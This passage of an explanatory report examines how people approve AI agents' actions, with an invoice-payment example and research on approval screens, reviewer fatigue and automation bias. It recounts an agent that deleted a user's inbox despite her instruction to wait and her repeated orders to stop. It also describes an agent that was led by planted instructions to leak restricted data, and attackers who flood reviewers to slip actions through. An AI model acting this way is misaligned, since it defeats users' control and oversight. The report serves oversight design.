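Standing rules can work better if they are narrow. AWS recommends making each standing approval revocable and limiting it to a specific command, resource or form of request. Higher-risk actions should be ineligible for standing approval or need regular reconfirmation. In the invoice example, the clerk could approve future payments of up to 500 dollars to one supplier's existing account, but a changed account number would trigger a new request. The finance manager should decide what the agent may never do, because a clerk under pressure to clear invoices has a reason to loosen the rules.

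### Enforcing the gate outside the AI

Even a well-chosen rule gives no protection if the agent can act without following it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. The agent began deleting her emails anyway.

In her post about the incident, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction was lost. Screenshots show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it kept issuing commands to delete old mail. She could not stop it from her phone and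 had to run to the computer.

Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox after tests had gone well for weeks. The OECD's incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue told the agent that it had stopped only when she ended every process on the machine, according to messages quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

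Yue relied on the agent itself to wait for her approval before each action. Her instruction was text for the language model to read, and the agent could still delete emails after compaction removed that text. A model might also misread such an instruction, or follow a planted one that contradicts it. Her orders to stop also depended on the agent to act on them. The problem didn't appear during weeks of successful use in a test inbox because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

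A gate outside the AI blocks an action until someone approves it. Yue's agent could have had permission to read and label messages but not to delete them. A separate program with permission to delete would then have deleted only the messages she had approved. If the agent had lost the instruction, it might have given her a confusing list of suggestions, but it would not have emptied her inbox. The program could also have stopped the deletions without the agent's cooperation.

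AWS describes an approval process for companies in which the workflow pauses before an action and sends a token to an approval application, which shows the request to a reviewer. The application, not the agent, holds the credentials to resume the workflow. If nobody answers in time, the request can go to another reviewer, and the safe default is usually to block the action.

The component that decides which actions need approval must also resist manipulation. AWS advises against leaving this decision to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because a forged invoice could cause the model to classify a payment as low-risk. A model may recommend which actions need approval, but fixed rules should determine the final result.

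Yan's prototype made errors even without an attacker. It sits between the agent and its tools and uses a language model to classify the tools from their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated rules forbidding each type of action, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but unnecessary prompts rose from 4% to 7%. If 11% of harmful payments bypassed a clerk who caught 90% of the rest, review would reduce the risk by a factor of 5, instead of the factor of 10 it would achieve if the clerk reviewed every payment.

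A deployer can test the gate by connecting a copy of the agent to a dummy bank account and telling it to ignore the approval rule and make a payment. The payment should fail however the deployer words the instruction and whichever route the agent uses to reach the account. If any attempt succeeds, the agent can make payments without the clerk's approval.

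## Showing the reviewer what an action will do

A gate can hold back every risky payment, but the clerk still has to decide which ones to refuse. To do that, the clerk needs to know what the company authorised, exactly what the payment will do, and how the agent's earlier steps bear on it. Suppose a permission prompt reads "Pay Northgate Supplies 4,200 dollars". It leaves out three facts that could each be a reason to refuse: the finance manager told the agent to leave disputed invoices alone, Northgate's account number is new, and the agent copied that number from an email instead of the company's supplier records.

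### Permitted steps with a forbidden outcome

A request can look acceptable even when the action would violate the user's instructions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the rows that the user said must not be shared.

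Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Highlighting the recipient helps a reviewer catch local violations, but in the auditor's case it draws attention to a permitted recipient.

A careful reviewer could open report.csv and see the rows, but that would not help with violations that involve a running total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes two forms of these. Suppose a manager must approve any spending above 5,000 dollars a month with one supplier. The agent could make six payments of 900 dollars in a month, none of which looks large. It could also get a 4,800-dollar order through the check and later add a 400-dollar delivery charge that nobody compares with the limit. In both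 cases, the reviewer could read the last invoice closely and find nothing wrong.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read a confidential document and send outside messages, so it can leak the document without exceeding either permission. Training the model to resist planted instructions does not remove this possibility, because the permissions still allow the leak. The deployer therefore needs some rules that apply to the whole task, and the approval prompt needs to show the facts those rules depend on, such as the month's total for the supplier.

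### Commands that hide their effects

A simpler problem is that programmers often cannot tell what the command in a permission prompt will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 31 of them, an uninformative permission prompt was among the causes. One agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Another needed to replace one word in a file but showed the user a long script that also handled errors and searched the result. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had let the agent act without asking for approval.

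These counts come from failures that someone thought worth reporting, and 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness without any demonstrated harm. The counts therefore do not measure how often prompts mislead people in ordinary use.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent's commands run but keeps their changes in a holding area. It lists the files the agent has created, altered or deleted, and the user then accepts or discards the changes. In 11 small test projects, a routine command did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3 it took the changes for normal behaviour, but they were still in the holding area, where a user could have rejected them. No people reviewed the changes, so the test did not measure how many users would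 have rejected them. In one case a setup script had overwritten the project's settings, which a busy programmer might also take for normal.

A holding area also works for drafts, database entries and batches of payments. The invoice agent could prepare a payment run in the bank's system and show the clerk the list before any money moves. A holding area cannot help with actions that take effect at once, such as reading a password, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files.

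### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of the prompt matters. Each of their 80 volunteers used one of four screens to judge six harmful and six harmless proposals, making 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email, cloud documents and purchasing.

| Screen | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
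|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor's case, reviewers read in the consequence statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. This was not labeled a violation, so reviewers had to compare it with the user's restriction, which appeared word for word at the top of the screen. They could also open the log entries behind the statement.

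Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when a consequence statement brought the relevant facts together. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate the second reduction at 7.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the consequence statement may not have reduced them at all. The evidence that it saved time compared with the log is a little firmer, but participants' workload ratings indicate that both screens were much more tiring than the short description.

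The statement did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on several steps. They approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. The sample is small, but one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. Hossain and colleagues suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account for such cases.

### Where the consequence statement comes from

The volunteers always saw correct statements. A deployed system has to work them out itself, and it cannot rely on the agent's explanation, which may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account. The monitor links each file the agent writes to everything the agent used to make it, so it can trace report.csv back to the raw invoice rows. A file of totals and a copy of the rows would both trace back to the same source, so the record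 also has to show whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

In a separate test without volunteers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, including 69 of 80 cumulative ones. When part of the record was missing, it detected only 51 of the 80.

These misses could cancel the benefit of the consequence statement. In the study with volunteers, people refused 58 of 80 cumulative violations with the statement and 51 of 80 with the log. If the monitor produced a correct statement for 69 of 80 violations, and reviewers overlooked every violation it missed, they would catch about 63% overall, no better than the 64% they caught with the log. Reviewers might still notice some of the missed violations, but a confident, incomplete statement could also discourage them from looking. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this with deliberately wrong statements.

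They also suggest having the monitor block clear violations and people decide the cases where the record is incomplete. The prompt would list what is missing.

### Clearer evidence and false confidence

A better-organised record can make reviewers faster and more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who checked the work of a web-browsing agent.

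In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary trace, a list of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed this.

The second study compared summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An invoice clerk could make the same mistake by approving a payment after seeing that the agent had read the invoice, matched the order and looked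 up the bank details, when those details belonged to a different supplier with a similar name.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds using the ordinary trace. Participants were barely more accurate with the new design, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly compared with 35 of 48 using the ordinary trace. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. With so few participants, the rise in confidence is only just distinguishable from chance, and the time saved is even less certain.

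The design may have encouraged this confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand to match the agent's account, even where it was wrong. Participants saw a green check mark next to each requirement the agent claimed to have met. Hossain and colleagues showed no check marks or verdicts, and their volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence statement than with the log. The comparison is loose because those volunteers were approving actions and never saw a false statement.

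### What a passed check leaves out

Programmers get much of their reassurance from automatic tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each and a coding agent that sometimes made deliberate errors. Some of these errors were silent defects, meaning that the code still passed the supplied tests. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

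They rarely missed a defect for want of any checking. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What happened | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

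In one task, the agent's code for a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 34 of the 43 misses, the programmer never produced such evidence. A prompt that included the right test result might have helped them, but it would not always be enough, since five programmers misread such evidence when they had it.

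Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions performed, compared with 10 of 36 in the first half. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the gain. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty (8% of participants fixed the hardest and 75% fixed the easiest), so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

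Experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, 12 from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits for their agents, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched them work. During review, many treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd. Some trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about, and one had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

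Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as practical adaptations to having more work than anyone could check in full. Designers can allow for them by marking where the agent departed from the plan, for reviewers who read the plan, and by listing the requirements that no test covered, for those who look for passed tests. The developers also complained that they had to review everything again whenever an agent corrected something, because the agent might have changed other parts too. Marking every change since the last review would spare them some of that work.

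### Design rules and their costs

For the auditor's file, a prompt based on this evidence would follow these rules:

| Rule | What the reviewer sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quote the user's restriction | "Summary totals only", above the request | Someone has to keep the original instruction, and the reviewer has to interpret it if it is vague |
| Show the exact action and approve only that | The file and recipient, with a new request if either changes | More prompts when the agent revises its work |
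| State the combined effect | "This file contains raw invoice rows" | Software has to track the source of every file, and will sometimes get it wrong |
| Link to the evidence and show gaps | The rows themselves, and a warning if a source is unknown | More reading, and delays when the record is incomplete |
| List what nobody has checked | "No test compared these totals with the ledger" | A long list that people may start to skim |
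| Hold the result back | The finished email as a draft | Slower work, and no help with actions that take effect at once |

If the invoice clerk used the consequence screen for all 10,000 monthly proposals, the volunteers' results imply about 47 more hours of review and about 580 more false refusals than with the short description. At the same hourly cost and correction time as before, the company would spend an extra 3,800 dollars a month. If 10 of the proposals were harmful, the clerk would stop about three more of them, at a cost of over 1,200 dollars each.

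The same screen costs much less per harmful action stopped when it is used where harm is concentrated. Suppose 300 of the proposals are payments to new or changed accounts, and these include 6 of the 10 harmful proposals. Using the detailed screen for those payments alone would cost about 110 dollars a month and stop nearly two additional harmful payments, at about 60 dollars each.

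## Keeping the number and pace of approvals within human limits

Even a well-designed permission prompt takes time to read. A deployer can estimate the monthly cost with a review budget:

hours of review = N × t / 3,600

N is the number of requests and t is the average number of seconds a decision takes. Hossain and colleagues measured a median of 33 seconds per decision with their consequence screen. At that pace, approving all 10,000 of the invoice agent's monthly actions takes about 92 hours. Spread over 20 working days, that is 500 requests and 4.6 hours a day.

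This is probably an underestimate. A few difficult cases can take several minutes each and pull the average above the median. The volunteers also made only 12 decisions each, in a session of about 20 minutes, so none of them came close to 400 requests. Refusals can add requests too. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, and the new route may also need approval.

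The budget is more useful when it starts from the time available. If the clerk can spend two hours a day on approvals, he or she can make about 218 decisions at 33 seconds each. A company whose agent sends 500 requests a day would need three such clerks, a slower agent or fewer requests.

### Why paying for the hours is not enough

Hiring more clerks allows 33 seconds for each request, but a clerk can spend that time looking at a fraudulent payment and still approve it. Psychologists describe several ways this happens, which need different remedies.

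The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited came from experiments on loss of vigilance, a decline in attention over time. People in these experiments watched a display for signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that such signals are brief, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, so a clerk who looks away for a moment misses nothing. The half-hour limit therefore does not apply directly to approvals, though regular breaks are still a sensible precaution.

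Habituation comes from repetition, so even well-rested people respond less to a prompt after seeing many like it. Browser warnings do not always lose their effect this way. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, observed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. A browser shows a malware warning only when it has a specific reason to suspect a site, whereas an agent may ask permission before every routine command. Akhawe and Felt recommended limiting the number of warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

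Reviewers of AI-written code also seem to approve more and comment less with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone.

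Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because it gives reviewers less to comment on. Each reviewer also gained experience while the agents were receiving updates, and the two effects are hard to separate with a median of 17 reviews per person.

### Rare harms are easier to miss

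The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it with a simulated baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the proportion of targets that people missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing one was cut from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

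Harmful proposals may be rarer still. If 10 of the invoice agent's 10,000 monthly proposals are harmful, their prevalence is 0.1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) studied a game whose players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, so a clerk who regularly catches duplicate payments may still overlook a hijacked bank account, which might turn up once a year.

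Searching for a weapon in a picture is different from checking an invoice, so 27% isn't a forecast of the clerk's catch rate. But people stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and this is a likely cause of misses in both tasks. The clerk might stop once the supplier's name and the amount look right, without checking the account number. A more reliable agent can make this worse. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked boxes that a mock AI model had drawn around letters in an image. As the model became more accurate, participants did better overall but accepted more of the boxes it had drawn around the wrong letter.

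The effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including a forced delay before answering and feedback from eye tracking on where people had not yet looked. Planting extra targets worked better. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. In one of two rounds, Becker and colleagues added 50 displays with feedback to the 250 real ones. For about half of the students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered among the real ones. The others saw the extra displays in a single block, and half of those contained a T. Both groups found more of the real Ts in the round with extra displays, and false alarms remained rare.

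In a second experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly on the kind that Becker and colleagues planted more often. So planting duplicate invoices would probably not help a clerk notice a changed bank account. The method also takes up review time, since adding 50 planted items for every 250 real ones means 20% more work.

### What people do when the requests exceed the budget

Many programmers respond to too many approval requests by turning some or all of them off. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, but Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns the prompts off, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a command. These figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began making its automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers.

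If a quarter of harmful actions occurred in sessions without prompts, a catch rate of 60% would fall to 45% overall.

Zhong and colleagues describe users who turn prompts off and accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. This is understandable, since 300 prompts at 33 seconds each would take 2 hours and 45 minutes. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Some users, however, replace approval with monitoring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Monitoring helps only if users notice the problem in time.

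A company's output can likewise grow faster than its pool of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Code changes submitted per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

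| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes had tripled, so the number with a written human comment still rose by about two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with each reviewer having a fairly fixed amount of attention for detailed work, although a reviewer who writes nothing may still have read the code carefully.

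The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects and any code that will be hard to maintain. The automated reviews may also have caught errors that people no longer looked for. The data therefore show that people scrutinized changes less, but not how much harm followed.

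### Asking less to catch more

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats attention as something that each request uses up. In its simulation, the chance that the reviewer judges the ℓ-th request correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

When the reviewer's capacity, C, is 25, reliability falls to 60% at the 45th request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th. Sending the reviewer more actions lets fewer dangerous ones run unseen, but it also makes every later judgment less reliable. The safest policy therefore sends only some actions for approval, and how many depends on the reviewer. The best policy sent 64% of actions at a capacity of 10 and 72% at a capacity of 50. At a capacity of 50, 22% of dangerous actions got through under this policy, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

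The company can use the same formula to set the invoice clerk's workload. Suppose the clerk has a capacity of 25 and starts fresh each morning, and the 10 harmful proposals a month arrive at random times of day. The company ranks proposals by risk and sends the clerk only the riskiest. The second column of the table is an assumption about how well this ranking works.

| Requests a day | Harmful proposals among them, per month | Average catch rate | Harmful proposals stopped per month | Clerk's time per day |
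|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (everything) | 10 | 27% | 2.7 | 4.6 hours |
| 200 | 9 | 38% | 3.4 | 1.8 hours |
| 40 | 8 | 94% | 7.5 | 22 minutes |
| 15 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 8 minutes |

With 40 requests a day, two harmful proposals a month never reach the clerk, but the clerk stops nearly three times as many as when reviewing everything. Cutting the requests further to 15 saves a few minutes and lets more harm through. Harmful proposals are also more common among the 40 requests, at one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, which should weaken the prevalence effect, a benefit the formula leaves out.

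The improvement depends on the ranking. If the company picked 40 proposals a day at random, the clerk would see less than one harmful proposal a month and do much worse than by reviewing everything. To match the results of reviewing everything, the ranking has to put about three of the ten harmful proposals among those the clerk reviews. Checking for new accounts and unusual amounts might achieve that, at least until a fraudster learns which payments go through without review.

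The catch rates are less certain, because they rest on Turan's assumed decline and real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught only 76% of harmful proposals with the best screen. If a fresh clerk does the same and tires at the same proportional rate, every figure for harm stopped falls by about a quarter. Forty requests a day would still be the best of the four options, but a clerk who tired much more slowly might do best by reviewing everything. Anthropic found that testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which supports the assumption that reviewers get worse, but not the exact rate.

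An attacker could deliberately exhaust the clerk. Turan simulated this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for approval, the attack had a 40% chance of success with 50 harmless actions. When it sent only 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions. With 250, about 80% of attacks succeeded under both policies. Sending fewer actions for approval therefore delays the problem but doesn't solve it. A deployer should also set a daily maximum, after which further requests wait for the next day or go to another reviewer. A surge in requests is a reason to stop the agent and find the cause.

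### Actions that cannot wait

Approval works only if the action can wait until someone has judged it. Suppose the invoice agent pays foreign suppliers, and the bank holds each exchange rate for 30 seconds. If a clerk needs 33 seconds to check a payment, the rate will expire first. If the clerk clicks "approve" before finishing the check, the approval is a formality. If the agent pays unless the clerk objects within 30 seconds, the clerk can veto a payment, but the agent no longer needs approval to make it.

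The company can often avoid this by asking for approval earlier. The clerk could approve the supplier, the account, the amount in euros and the worst acceptable exchange rate that morning, leaving the agent to choose only when to pay. When the agent must act quickly to prevent harm, it can first do something reversible. For example, it might put a suspicious payment on hold, then ask the clerk whether to cancel it. If neither method is possible, the deployer should count the action as unreviewed and require the agent to be reliable enough to act without the clerk.

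A queue can create the same time pressure even when no single action is urgent. A clerk who takes 33 seconds over each request can handle 500 in an eight-hour day with time to spare. If 1,000 arrive, about 130 will be unanswered at the end of the day. To clear them, the clerk has to judge faster. Reviewers of insurance claims and military targets have reportedly ended up spending only seconds on a case. A deployer can prevent this by making the agent stop proposing actions when the queue reaches a fixed length, so that the agent works at the clerk's pace.

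### Using risk to assign one or two radiologists

Breast screening provides the best evidence that dividing expert attention by risk can save time without losing accuracy. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and Lund University says these specialists are in short supply. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

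*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Counting these cancers is an important test because a faster method could look efficient while missing tumours. The detection rates come from an earlier report on the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

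| Result | With AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also reduced the screen-reading workload by 44.2%. The radiologists caught a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished cancer from its absence, rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This meets the trial's requirement that the rate be no more than 20% higher, but it does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

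The trial cannot separate the benefit of assigning readers by risk from the benefit of marking suspicious areas. The radiologists also examined images themselves rather than approving actions an AI had proposed. To copy the method, a company would need a risk score it has tested on many of its own cases.

MASAI saved time by removing the second reader from most cases, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. That caution seems justified, because when researchers ran the same version of the AI on past Norwegian mammograms, it gave a score of 10 to only 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other 12.9% had lower scores, and a programme that skipped human review for those women could have missed them. For the invoice agent, the closest equivalent would be to have one clerk check the 40 riskiest proposals each day and a second clerk independently check the 15 riskiest of those.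 The second check would take about eight minutes.

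## Why reviewers defer to the machine

A clerk who has plenty of time to check a payment may still accept the invoice agent's proposal without checking it. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite evidence that contradicts it. For example, the clerk might approve a payment to the wrong account because the prompt reads "bank details verified". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the agent marks three payments as unusual, the clerk might skim the others and overlook a fraudulent one.

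Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event, these people were more likely to miss it than people who had no computer. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully accurate instruments.

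Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributed both errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do pays less attention to whatever a machine is already handling, especially if the machine has been reliable. That person may then fail to look at contrary evidence, look at it without taking it in, or notice it and explain it away. An invoice clerk might never open the supplier's record, open it without noticing that two digits differ, or see the difference and assume that the supplier has changed banks. Putting the record in the permission prompt solves only the first problem.

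### Experts given wrong advice

Expertise does not prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

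| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was correct | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 people) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 people) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the work.

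If these percentages were catch rates, review would reduce risk by a factor of about 1.2 with the least experienced readers and 1.8 with the most experienced. But they are only a rough guide, because a radiologist could reject the AI's rating and still choose the wrong one. The 12 images may also have been harder to rate, and nobody rated them without AI to check. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

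In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings on their own, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that the most experienced readers are unaffected by the AI's mistakes.

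A missing warning can mislead experts as much as a false one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (July 2026) describes a study by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

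The team also tracked the readers' eyes. With the tool, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second in these cases, compared with 0.47 unaided, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are probably too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

The same readers did better with the tool than without it on healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases, up from 21%. The tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and in one healthy case with scores of 35% and 10%, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. An invoice agent that shows a low risk score beside each payment could reassure a clerk in the same way, even when the score is wrong.

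Doctors have made errors of commission with real patients too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth the patient received unnecessary drugs. These clinicians still caught a much larger share of the errors than the radiologists did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

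### Flawed advice from a language model

Unlike radiology tools, an AI agent usually explains its proposals in fluent prose. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians would follow wrong advice written this way. The 44 participants diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

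| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include three cases without errors. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group, they made the correct first choice in about 62% of the altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians avoided the errors by not reading them, which a clerk who has to answer a permission prompt can't do.

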